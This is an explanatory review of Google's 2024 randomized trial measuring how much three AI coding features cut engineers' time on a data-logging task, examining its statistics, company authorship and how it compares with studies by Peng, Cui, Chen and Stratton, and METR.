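# Google's 2024 randomized trial of AI assistance on an enterprise coding task

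## What Google tested: the engineers, the AI features and the task

In June and July 2024, Google ran a randomized trial with 96 of its software engineers to measure how much time AI saves on coding. Half of them used three AI features on a standard programming task, and the other half did the same task without them. The best estimate is that AI cut the time by about 21%, with an uncertainty range from about 40% less time to 3% more. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, which they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025. All nine worked for Google, which built the AI tools.

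### Two earlier estimates

Few measurements of this kind existed, and the best known came from a small exercise. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 programmers through the freelancing platform Upwork and asked them to write a toy web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Forty-five of the freelancers, chosen at random, had access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that proposes lines and whole functions as the programmer types. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Among those who finished, Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%. This is a reduction in time, though people often round it to 56% and quote it as a gain in speed. Copilot users did more than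 twice as much work per hour. The estimate of the time saved is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 89%.

The other estimate comes from ordinary work inside companies. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in 2024, analyzed experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more pull requests a week. A pull request is a package of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge, used here as a rough measure of output. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. Estimates for the individual companies ranged from 18% at Accenture to 54% at the manufacturer. According to *Vibe Coding*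 (2026), a review of the field, every later study that extended the question to a broader population found a smaller gain than Peng's 56%.

Neither result settled the question for a company like Google. Peng and colleagues had timed people precisely, but those people were freelancers working on a toy problem. Cui and colleagues had observed professionals at their real jobs, but could only count the pieces of work they finished, not measure how long each one took. Paradis and colleagues wanted to time engineers in a corporate setting.

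### The engineers and the random draw

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. When people choose their own tools, as they normally do, the reasons for their choice may also affect their output. In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) compared about 36,000 Google developers who took up an AI editing feature during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. They found that adoption was associated with 17.5% more submitted code changes a month. They adjusted for role, region, seniority and much else, but conceded that the phase of a developer's work could still influence when adoption happened. A developer who moves from planning to coding has a reason to try the feature and will submit more code anyway.

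A team separate from the researchers recruited full-time engineers from across Google by email. Candidates needed at least a year at the company, proficiency in C++, a record of submitting code to the company's shared repository, and some experience with the kind of task in the study. They also had to work mainly in Cider V, Google's variant of the code editor VS Code, so none had to learn an unfamiliar editor during the session.

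Each recruit first spent up to 30 minutes on a questionnaire about their experience with AI and attitudes toward it. Everyone then received up to 30 minutes of training in the AI features, including those who would later work without them, because Paradis and colleagues offered the training as an incentive to take part. They then randomly assigned 48 engineers to each group. Because assignment came after the questionnaire and training, engineers could not tailor their answers to their group, and a difference in training cannot explain a difference in speed. Both groups then did the same coding task, with setup instructions to switch the AI features on for one group and off for the other. Afterward, the engineers completed a second questionnaire. They knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard some of them worked.

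With 48 engineers in each group, random assignment could still leave the groups different by chance. In the AI group, 44% of the engineers reported coding for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% in the control group. The difference is not statistically significant, but it could affect the comparison because engineers who code for longer each day were also faster at the task. The groups were nearly the same in seniority and familiarity with C++.

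### Three features, none of them an agent

The first feature, AI code completion, predicts what the programmer is about to type and shows one or several lines in light grey, which the programmer can accept by pressing tab. Editors have long offered completions. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) says the conventional kind uses rule-based engines that analyze the structure of the code. The version in the trial adds a language model to these engines.

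Smart Paste predicts the changes an engineer will make to pasted code. Forte and Revaj (2024), in *Smart Paste for context-aware adjustments to pasted code*, report that Google's engineers immediately modify about a quarter of what they paste. If an engineer pastes a second copy of a function that rounds numbers down, in a place where the code lacks one that rounds up, Smart Paste suggests the new name and operators. It strikes through the text it would delete and shows the text it would insert in grey, and the engineer again presses tab to accept.

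The third feature, natural language to code, proposes edits only when the engineer asks for them. The engineer places the cursor or selects some code, opens a small window and types a request such as "implement also for days", then reviews the proposed edit and applies or rejects it. The feature closely resembles Transform Code, another editing feature. Tabachnyk and colleagues studied the adoption of Transform Code and describe it as intended for small changes, not complete implementations.

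Each of the three features suggested code at one spot and waited for a human decision. None was an agent in the current sense, a system that works through a long job by itself, opening files, running tests and revising its code until they pass. In June 2024, the month the trial began, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024), co-written by Satish Chandra, who is also an author of the trial, reported only "initial evidence of feasibility" for automating larger tasks. The trial's result therefore applies to the assistants of mid-2024 and does not directly measure what happens when a programmer hands over a whole task.

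All three features were already in production, and every engineer at Google who used Cider V had access to them. Chandra and Tabachnyk report that engineers were accepting 37% of the completions they saw, and that completion accounted for half of all code characters, excluding pasted text. Smart Paste was on by default in the company's most used editor. Working "without AI" therefore meant that some members of the control group lost a tool they used every day. It is hard to tell how many, because habits varied. Participants were asked about 13 areas of their work, from debugging to writing documents, and on average reported using AI more than once a week in 3.3 of them.

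Engineers who rely on code completion may be slower without it, which would widen the gap between the groups. The trial measures the effect of removing AI tools from a workforce trained and partly accustomed to using them. That effect could be larger than the benefit of introducing the tools to a workforce new to them. Paradis and colleagues looked for a larger benefit among frequent users of AI and found no significant one, but they acknowledge that 96 people are too few to settle such differences.

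### The task

The designers started with Peng's web server task but wanted one closer to the work Google's engineers do regularly. They also wanted it to draw on the full range of the company's internal tools and be short enough for a study session.

The researchers chose a data-logging task. Participants started from an existing changelist, Google's term for a proposed set of code changes, or pull request, which contained ten files and 474 lines of code. They had to load it into their editor and extend it into a new service that would log messages from a fake product to Google's internal file storage. The instructions specified the server side and the format of the log messages. Participants also had to update the data-structure files, the test files and the build files, which tell the system how to assemble the program, and then build and test the result. The task counted as complete when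 all tests passed.

None of the engineers had seen this code before, so much of the task was finding and reading what they needed to learn how the existing files fitted together and what Google's standards require of such a service. Peng's freelancers had received a skeleton and a short specification for a program that turns a request string into a response string. Before the trial, eight engineers tried Google's task, four with AI and four without. The designers expected it to take between 30 minutes and 2.5 hours of development time, which is long for an experiment but short for real engineering work.

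### What counts as time on task

The trial's outcome is time on task, which Paradis and colleagues define as the time a participant spent in Cider V, in a workspace set up for the study, and in related coding tools such as code search and debuggers. The count starts when the participant creates the workspace and stops at their last observed interaction with the editor. It excludes training and questionnaires. Recorded times ranged from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes, with a mean of 104.

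The definition leaves some cases open. Twenty minutes spent sketching a design on a whiteboard would count if time on task is the whole span from first event to last, but not if it is the sum of active periods. Paradis and colleagues do not explain how they treated idle time. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes a Google system that joins logged events into one session if they belong to the same task and lie within ten minutes of each other. Slides by Jaspan and Green (2024), from the month the trial began, still show the ten-minute rule. Under that rule, a five-minute pause for thought counts as coding, but a twenty-minute one does not. The trial may have used the same rule, but that is a guess. The treatment of idle time would distort the comparison only if AI changed where people do their thinking, which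 it might, for instance by keeping them at the screen to read suggestions.

Google stopped counting time at an engineer's last interaction, whether or not the tests passed, so someone who gave up after ten minutes is recorded as very fast. Three of the 96 engineers did not finish. The simple averages, 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, are based on 47 and 46 people and so appear to omit these three, but the regressions behind the 21% estimate list all 96. The shortest time, 4.4 minutes, is hard to reconcile with a task that should take at least half an hour. That participant may have given up or done much of the work outside the study workspace. Because the regressions use the logarithm of time, they give great weight to very short durations. On a rough calculation, this single participant shifts the estimated time reduction by about five percentage points, upward if the person was in the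 AI group and downward if in the control group. Peng and colleagues had avoided this problem by stopping the clock at the first submission that passed every test, but that excluded everyone who never passed. Google's rule also gives a longer time to an engineer who passes the tests and then spends fifteen minutes tidying the code in the editor than to one who stops at once.

The trial counted clumsy code as a full success if it passed the tests. Paradis and colleagues write that questions about the effect of AI on code quality "were not explored", and the tests are a weaker safeguard here than in Peng's earlier experiment. Peng's freelancers could read their twelve tests but not change them, whereas Google's engineers had to update the test files as part of the task. At Google, a colleague normally reviews a changelist before it enters the repository, but the trial ended before that step.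 If AI led someone to write code that a reviewer would send back, the result does not include the time needed to fix it.

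## What the 21% means and how uncertain it is

The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes on the task, 16% less than the 114 minutes averaged by those without it. Paradis and colleagues arrived at 21% by analyzing the logarithms of the times instead of the minutes, which raises the estimate, and adjusting for differences between the engineers, which lowers it.

### From minutes to a percentage

The gap in minutes is noisy. Paradis and colleagues report standard errors, which measure how far an average is likely to be from its true value by chance, of 9.3 minutes for the AI group and 8.1 for the control group. They publish no test on the raw minutes, but a calculation from these two figures gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 42 minutes saved to 6 minutes lost. Such an interval is built by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments. The same calculation gives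 a p-value of about 0.15, meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. That is above the 5% threshold researchers conventionally use for statistical significance.

Individual times ranged from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes, so the slowest engineers strongly influence a plain average. An engineer who takes 240 minutes instead of 120 moves the average four times as much as one who takes 60 instead of 30, though both have doubled their time. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so the two doublings count the same. This suits the question because a coding assistant plausibly saves a share of the time rather than a fixed number of minutes.

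However, taking logarithms of these data makes the doubtful 4.4-minute record by far the most extreme value. It lies 4.3 standard deviations below the average log time, while the longest time lies only 1.7 above it.

The preferred model is a linear regression:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × heavy coding + d × seniority + e × prior AI use + error

"AI" is 1 for engineers with the features switched on and 0 for the rest. "Heavy coding" is 1 for those who reported coding for five or more hours a day and 0 for the rest. Seniority is the engineer's job level at Google, from 3 to 7, and prior AI use is the number of work areas, out of 13, in which the engineer used AI more than once a week. The analysis adjusts for these last three variables, called covariates. The coefficient b is the difference in average log time between engineers with and without AI who have the same values for all three. Because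 exp(b) is the ratio of their times, the time reduction in percent is (1 − exp(b)) × 100.

Paradis and colleagues estimate b at −0.24. Since exp(−0.24) is 0.79, engineers with AI took an estimated 79% as long as those without it, a reduction of 21%. The 95% interval for b runs from −0.51 to 0.03. Converting the published limits the same way gives a range from 40% less time to 3% more. The p-value is 0.086, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

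Although the result missed the threshold, the trial gives fairly good reason to think AI saved some time on this task, but little idea how much. Nearly all of the interval lies on the side of a saving, and values near its middle fit the data better than values at its ends. By calculation, a 38% reduction fits exactly as well as no reduction, because the two are equally far from the 21% estimate on the log scale.

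Paradis and colleagues say the trial was adequately powered for its main effect, meaning large enough to detect it. That would be true for an effect near the 56% reduction that Peng and colleagues had found among freelancers, but it seems doubtful for one of 21%. Based on the published standard error of 0.14, a trial of this size would find a significant result only about 40% of the time if AI really cut time by 21%. Raising that to the usual target of 80% would take about 250 engineers. By the same calculation, only estimated reductions of 24% or more would be significant, so if the true reduction were 21%, every significant reduction would be an overestimate.

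### Less time and more speed

A 21% reduction in time means that the engineers with AI worked about 27% faster, because speed is work divided by time and 1 divided by 0.79 is about 1.27. In the time it takes to do eight such tasks without AI, an engineer with AI would do about ten. These figures and the other conversions to speed below are calculated from the published coefficient and its interval.

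The phrase "21% faster" blurs the difference between a change in time and a change in speed. In the trial's own paper, Paradis and colleagues describe developers as "about 21% faster" and report a "21% increase in development speed", though their formula gives a change in time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) also list Google's result among the "speedups" in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which reports a later trial by the research nonprofit METR. They acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" properly refers to rates, while they report changes in time.

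The percentage change in time and the percentage change in speed are nearly the same size for small effects but differ widely for large ones. At the unfavorable end of Google's interval, 3% more time means 3% lower speed, while at the favorable end, 40% less time means 67% higher speed.

The distinction also changes how the trial compares with earlier work. Paradis and colleagues write that their 21% aligns with the 26% that Cui and colleagues found at three companies. But Cui and colleagues measured a rate of output, pull requests per week, so the comparable figure from Google is 27%, almost the same as the 26%.

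That agreement is partly luck, because both estimates are very uncertain. Google's interval, expressed as speed, runs from 3% slower to 67% faster, and the interval from Cui and colleagues runs from roughly 6% to 46% more output. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined four estimates from company settings, including Google's and two from Cui and colleagues. The pooled effect was positive but small, at 0.19 standard deviations, and far from statistically significant (p = 0.448).

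### Why adjustment shrinks the estimate

Paradis and colleagues ran a simple comparison of log times and three regressions with different covariates. The table sets these beside the raw averages.

| Analysis | b | Time reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes, no adjustment | none | 16% (calculated) | about 0.15 (calculated) |
| Log time, no adjustment | −0.29 (calculated) | 25% (calculated) | 0.038 |
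| Log time, adjusted for C++ use and data-logging expertise | −0.30 | 26% | below 0.05 |
| Log time, adjusted for coding hours, seniority and prior AI use (preferred) | −0.24 | 21% | 0.086 |
| Log time, adjusted for all five | −0.25 | 22% (calculated) | below 0.10 |

The calculated −0.29 comes from the published correlation of −0.21 between having AI and log time.

Taking logarithms alone moves the reduction from 16% to about 25%. The 16% figure is based on average minutes, which slow engineers affect most, and is the better guide to the total engineer-hours a company would save. The log figure is closer to the proportional saving for a typical engineer. The averages in minutes also appear to omit the three engineers who did not finish, which may explain part of the gap.

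Adjusting for coding hours then shrinks the estimate from −0.30 to −0.24 in the preferred regression. Heavy coders made up 44% of the AI group but only 28% of the control group, and they took 32% less time than the others, regardless of group (a coefficient of −0.38). The AI group would therefore have been somewhat quicker even without the AI features. Multiplying the difference in shares by the size of that coefficient gives (0.44 − 0.28) × 0.38 = 0.06, which is the whole difference between the two estimates.

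The other covariates barely affect the estimate. Each step up in seniority was associated with 15% less time on the task, but the two groups had nearly the same average seniority. The coefficient for prior AI use was zero to two decimal places. Proficiency in C++ and expertise in data logging did not predict time either. This surprised Paradis and colleagues, who suggest that their engineers may have been too similar for such differences to show.

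### Which analysis deserves more weight

The simple comparison is statistically significant and the preferred regression is not, but the evidence from the two analyses is almost the same. The standard error is about 0.14 in both, and the estimates differ by only about 0.05, roughly a third of one standard error. That difference is enough to move the p-value across the 0.05 threshold.

Paradis and colleagues combine two results in their abstract. They write that AI "significantly shortened" the time on task and estimate the effect at about 21%. The statistically significant result is the unadjusted reduction of about 25%, while the 21% comes from a regression and was not significant, as they state in the body of the paper. They do note in the abstract that the confidence interval is large.

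Random assignment makes the simple comparison fair on average over many repetitions of the trial, but in this one, chance gave the AI group an advantage in coding hours. Analysts usually prefer to correct for such an imbalance if the characteristic strongly predicts the outcome and AI could not have influenced it. Coding hours meet both conditions, provided that the engineers reported them in the questionnaire before assignment, as seems likely. Although the imbalance was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), it still matters because even a modest imbalance in a strong predictor shifts the result.

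The adjusted figure is open to criticism because Paradis and colleagues chose the model behind it after seeing the data. They ran three regressions and named the best by two measures of fit: adjusted R², the share of the variation in log time that a model explains after a penalty for extra variables, and the p-value of the model as a whole. Choosing a model this way leaves room to favor a welcome answer, and the ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the choice. However, they chose the smallest of the three estimates and passed over the only significant one, which suggests they weren't trying to impress. The regression with all five covariates avoids the problem because it follows the full framework they set out and so requires no selection by fit. It gives 22%.

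The adjusted estimates therefore deserve more weight than the simple comparison, but none of them fits the data closely. The preferred model has an adjusted R² of 0.095, so it leaves about 90% of the variation in log time unexplained. Much of the difference in speed between engineers came from factors that Google did not measure or could not capture with these variables.

Researchers who register a trial deposit a dated plan before they see the results, stating the main comparison, its covariates and how they will treat people who do not finish. Paradis and colleagues state five hypotheses and explain the reasoning behind them, but mention no registration. Without a plan, an outsider cannot tell whether the team chose to use logarithms, these covariates and this handling of the unfinished sessions before or after looking at the data.

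The omission is common. Maier and colleagues note a "widespread absence of preregistration" in the literature they reviewed. They rated the Google trial as raising "some concerns" about bias, the middle of three grades. Of the ten randomized studies of productivity in their analysis, only Google's and METR's avoided the worst grade. But preregistration is feasible for this kind of research. Borg (2025) preregistered an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, on whether AI assistance makes code harder for other people to maintain.

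The estimate ranges from 16% to 26% depending on the choice of analysis. That spread of 10 percentage points is much smaller than the preferred model's confidence interval, which spans 43 points. A better analysis plan would have removed the uncertainty about which estimate to use, but narrowing the confidence interval would have required more engineers.

### Did some engineers benefit more?

Paradis and colleagues also asked whether the effect of AI depended on who was using it. They predicted that heavy coders, senior engineers and frequent users of AI would all gain more. They tested each characteristic in a separate regression with an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of AI differs between kinds of engineer.

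For coding hours, the interaction term is −0.29, with a standard error of 0.29. The published coefficients imply that AI reduced time by 35% among heavy coders and by 13% among everyone else. The calculated 95% interval for the interaction term runs from about −0.87 to 0.29, so heavy coders could have gained far more than the others or noticeably less. The published shares imply that there were only about 21 heavy coders in the AI group and 13 in the control group.

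Even so, Paradis and colleagues call their hypothesis about coding hours "partially supported" because the interaction is large and the regression containing it is significant as a whole (p = 0.018). The regression's overall significance does not help their case, because that test only checks whether AI, coding hours and their interaction together predict time better than a model with none of them. Heavy coders were faster and the AI group was faster, so the regression can pass that test without any interaction.

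The abstract omits this qualification. Paradis and colleagues describe it there as "an interesting effect" that engineers who code for longer each day were faster with AI, and they kept the sentence for the 2025 ICSE conference. Someone who reads only the abstract will take a possible pattern among 34 heavy coders for a finding. Papers in this field often present tendencies as results. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on coding assistants and productivity, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found that positive results were more common among perceptions and reported tendencies than among objective measurements and statistical tests.

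The evidence on the other two characteristics is even weaker. The interaction with seniority has a p-value of 0.706, and the one with prior AI use has a p-value of 0.235. Both point in the predicted direction, as the interaction with coding hours does, yet here Paradis and colleagues declare the hypotheses "rejected". That is too strong, because a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference. They then suggest that senior engineers "may work even faster" with AI, which a p-value of 0.706 does not support. Senior engineers were faster overall, but that doesn't show that AI helped them more.

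Paradis and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of a link with prior AI use, including that the tools are so easy to learn that practice adds little, and that they lack an expert mode. Any of these could be right, but the small sample is enough to explain the result. The standard error of the interaction with coding hours is about twice that of the main effect, so measuring such a difference as precisely as the trial measured the overall effect would take at least four times as many engineers. Paradis and colleagues also recommend larger samples for this purpose.

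### Slips in the published numbers

The October 2024 preprint contains several reporting errors. The most confusing is in the average log times, which it gives as 4.6 with AI and 4.3 without. Those figures would make the AI group slower, but the same sentence describes it as significantly faster. The two numbers were almost certainly swapped. The coefficients from the regression with coding hours and their interaction, combined with the share of heavy coders in each group, imply averages of about 4.3 with AI and 4.6 without. The raw minutes and all the other regressions also indicate that the AI group was faster.

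The preprint also gives the overall mean time as 104.4 minutes with a "standard error" of 60.3. The second figure must be the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual times. The standard error of the mean, calculated from it, is about 6 minutes. Paradis and colleagues name Student's t-test as their simple comparison, but they report 83.6 degrees of freedom. A fractional value belongs to Welch's version of the test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. Neither error affects the 21% estimate.

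The mismatch between the 93 engineers in the average minutes and the 96 in the regressions is more serious. The number cannot be 96 in every column of the regression table, because two of the regressions use engineers' answers on C++ and one engineer has no recorded answer. An answer on coding hours is probably missing too, because no whole number out of 48 engineers rounds to the 28% reported for the control group, but 13 out of 47 does. One missing answer would change little, but the three engineers who did not finish could matter more. Google could show how much by publishing the preferred regression with and without them.

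## Company authorship and the limits of one setting

Only Google can run that check, because only Google holds the data. Its control of the trial is a conflict of interest and a reason for caution, but does not prove that the result is biased. A result from one narrow setting can also be sound without applying elsewhere.

### The conflict of interest

All nine authors worked for Google, and Paradis and colleagues describe the tools they evaluated as their own team's. They admit that they could not "fully eliminate the risk" this creates. They also had a view about the answer, since they write that their team is "bullish" on the speed gains AI coding tools will bring. The result mattered to the company too. They explain that continued investment in such tools depends on measuring what the organization gains in time or output, and they conclude that their findings support that investment.

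The Google researchers give two reasons for not using outsiders. The AI features were available only inside Google, and intellectual property constraints made it difficult to hand the work to an outside vendor. The lack of outside access explains why the participants were Google employees, but not why the analysts were. Intellectual property is a stronger reason for designing the task in-house, since it used proprietary infrastructure, than for analyzing the results there. The main analysis needs only one row per engineer, with a time, a group and a few characteristics, so an outsider could do it without seeing Google's code.

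At least one company has since shared more sensitive records with university researchers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on a software firm's pull requests and logs of AI use. The firm took no part in the analysis or the writing, but the research agreement keeps its name secret, so readers cannot check the paper's account against other information about the firm.

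Using outside analysts does not guarantee that the evidence will be public either. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outside analysts at Google might have worked under similar limits, though they would have had less at stake in the answer.

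### What an outsider cannot check

Google's researchers had a motive to find a benefit, but the published results don't show whether it affected the estimate. The abstract leans in Google's favor. Readers can correct for that because the paper reports the full result, but they can't correct for what Google has not disclosed.

Paradis and colleagues do not name the language model behind the three features, so readers cannot compare it with models on the market or judge how far later models have surpassed it. They also do not release data on individual participants. They offer to share the task instructions on request, but outsiders could not repeat the task because it requires Google's internal storage and build systems.

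Readers also can't know whether Google ran other trials and left them unpublished, which could matter a great deal for an estimate this imprecise. If AI really cut time by 10% and a company ran three trials of this size, the most favorable one would show a reduction of about 20% on average, based on the published standard error. Selection alone is a less plausible explanation for the whole effect, because if AI made no difference, it would take about fourteen trials for the best one to average 21%. There is no evidence that Google held back any trials, but a public registration would have made this easier to check.

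Participants could also have biased the result because they knew which group they were in. Engineers can see whether suggestions appear, so a coding assistant has no equivalent of the dummy pill used in drug trials. Their employer, which was evaluating its own product, told the AI group to use the features and the control group to switch them off just after training in them. Some in the control group may have been annoyed and worked more slowly, which would inflate the estimate, while others may have tried harder to prove that they could manage without the features, which would shrink it.

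The designers also had some freedom in choosing the task. Code suggestions plausibly work well on a job with clear instructions, existing files to build on and tests that show when it is finished. But the task also required engineers to find their way around unfamiliar code, and none of the three features was built to help with that. The designers could in principle have used the pre-test to pick a task that favored the tools, but they would have learned very little from four people on each side.

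Several features of the trial limited how far researchers hoping for a favorable result could have biased it. Random assignment kept them from giving AI to the faster engineers, and a separate team recruited the participants. Task times came from logs rather than engineers' own estimates. The paper also passed peer review for the ICSE conference, although reviewers usually judge a manuscript without access to the underlying data.

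Paradis and colleagues published findings that a team writing an advertisement would have had little reason to include, which is perhaps the best evidence of good faith. They reported that the effect lost statistical significance after adjustment, declared two of their five hypotheses rejected, and preferred an estimate less than half the size of Peng's for GitHub Copilot, a competing product. These disclosures do not rule out unpublished trials or a favorable task, but they make deliberate distortion less likely.

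### From one task to other work

Even if the estimate is unbiased, it applies directly to only one task. Paradis and colleagues warn in their abstract against assuming that the size of the effect will hold more broadly, with other tools or at later times.

The task had a known end point, unlike much everyday work at Google. Paradis and colleagues note that real problems often have no obvious or definitive solution. They designed the task to take no more than three hours, whereas larger projects involve deciding what to build and coordinating with other people. The trial also excluded engineers with less than a year at Google, so it gives no direct evidence about new hires. New hires might gain more from AI suggestions because they know less of the codebase, or they might be worse at spotting bad ones.

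Generalizing the result to other companies is even harder. Google's engineers keep their code in one enormous shared repository and use tools built around it, and the company's AI features were tailored to that environment. Paradis and colleagues think differences between participants are the most likely reason their estimate is so much smaller than Peng's. They note that about 45% of Peng's participants were self-employed and about half earned less than $10,000 a year. This explanation is reasonable but untested, because the tasks and tools also differed.

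The effect of AI can vary a good deal even inside one company. At the firm He and colleagues studied, the gain in pull requests was mostly in newer repositories, with barely any in old ones. Google's task resembled both kinds of work, since engineers built a new service but had to fit it into existing infrastructure.

Time is the most obvious limit. Paradis and colleagues expected the effect to grow as models improved and developers became more skilled at using them, and they called the true effect "a moving target". Since then, many programmers have moved from assistants to agents. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared the two kinds of tool using records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, and cover about 300 million events, such as code submissions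 and calendar meetings.

Companies adopted the tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compared the change at each company after adoption with the change over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them or never did. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without AI. It is weaker than random assignment, but the study covers far more people, doing their ordinary work.

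| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (not significant) | 30% more |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (not significant) | 23% more |
| Issues and projects completed | Small increase (not significant) | Small increase (not significant), at most 12% |

The three features in the Google trial are assistants rather than agents. Agents had a much larger effect on the amount of code than assistants did, so the 21% figure would be a poor guide to current tools, even at Google. It also cannot simply be scaled up, because an agent changes what the engineer does. An engineer who reviews one agent's work while another runs in the background may spend just as long in the editor and finish more.

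### From time on task to company output

The assistants' effect on code output in the table is also well below the 27% gain in speed implied by the Google trial. This is partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a company that adopted the tools, including people who rarely or never used them, and partly because engineers do much besides coding. In the Google trial, 64% of participants reported coding for four hours a day or less. If an engineer codes for four hours of an eight-hour day and AI cuts that time by 21%, the saving is about 50 minutes, or a tenth of the day. The saving is smaller if the engineer's other coding is less suited to AI than the study task was.

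Code review, which the Google trial left out, also matters. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. Engineers wrote more code, but the extra code piled up awaiting approval.

To measure output, Chen and Stratton counted the issues and larger projects that companies marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. An issue counts as resolved once the code is in use. Agents produced no statistically significant increase, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Because a simple count would miss companies using AI to take on bigger issues, Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer. They found no sign that the average had changed.

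According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The tools also led to more releases in popular app stores, without a corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews.

A company can relieve the bottleneck, though with drawbacks. In June 2025, the firm in the study by He and colleagues set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and it had nearly done so after ten months. Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The firm relied increasingly on automated review, and human reviewers more often approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality held up, at least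 in the short run. The firm's target was for merged pull requests, not finished products, so the near-doubling does not contradict the small gains that Chen and Stratton found in completed work.

The Google estimate can still be correct. A tool can save an engineer 21% of the time on a task while the company gains much less, because other people and other stages limit how quickly work is finished. A manager who used the figure to forecast output or cut staff would be assuming that review, planning and testing speed up by the same amount.

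### What Google has reported since

Google has since published other figures on AI coding, but they measure different things from the trial and so do not update its result. The best known is the share of Google's new code that AI writes. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai put it at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024. Human engineers still review this code.

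The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of time saved. It rises when an engineer accepts a line that would have taken two seconds to type, and also when an engineer accepts a faulty function and spends ten minutes repairing it. The figure also depends on how a company counts. Chandra and Tabachnyk reported in June 2024 that code completion alone accounted for half of the characters, but that October Google put the share for all AI-generated code at 25%. The share is unlikely to have halved in four months while the tools were improving, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

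Pichai also said that engineers were beginning to direct teams of agents. He gave the example of a complex code migration, which moves existing software to a new system or format. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that agents and engineers completed it six times faster than they could have a year earlier. That would be a far larger effect than the trial's, but it comes from a single project that had no control group and that the company chose to publicize. Semafor calls such comparisons "pretty impossible to fact-check".

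Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, made a more sober statement in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which assesses the risks of a new AI model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that AI is automating some parts of this research and development, but humans remain involved.

This does not conflict with a 21% saving on a coding task, because progress in AI also depends on ideas, computing power and the time that experiments take to run. If coding took up a quarter of a research project, cutting coding time by 21% would shorten the project by only about 5%. Google's incentives also differ, since a large speed-up is good news for the company in a paper about coding tools but a warning sign in a safety report, where it could call for stricter precautions. Neither the DeepMind finding nor Pichai's figures come from an experiment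 that randomly assigned which engineers could use agents.

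## Does the Google trial count against METR's finding?

Nine months after the Google team published its estimate, METR reported a result in the opposite direction. In its randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The Google trial is a weak reason to doubt this result, because the developers, code and tools differed between the two trials in ways that could plausibly reverse the effect.

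### What METR did

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained about 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each.

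The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but they happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for those forecasts, Becker and colleagues estimated the slowdown at 19%. In a later update, METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39% more time.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated a cut of 20%.

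### An argument few writers have made

Few writers have used the Google trial to dispute METR's result. Newman's detailed early response, *Not So Fast* (2025), contrasted METR's result with the 26% gain in output from the field experiments by Cui and colleagues. Goedecke's *METR's AI productivity study is really good* discussed possible explanations without citing Google. DX's *METR’s study on how AI affects developer productivity* appeared in a newsletter that also summarized the Google trial, but it does not compare the two. Researchers who cite Google's 21% figure tend to be cautious about it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) and *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) both note that it lost statistical significance after adjustment.

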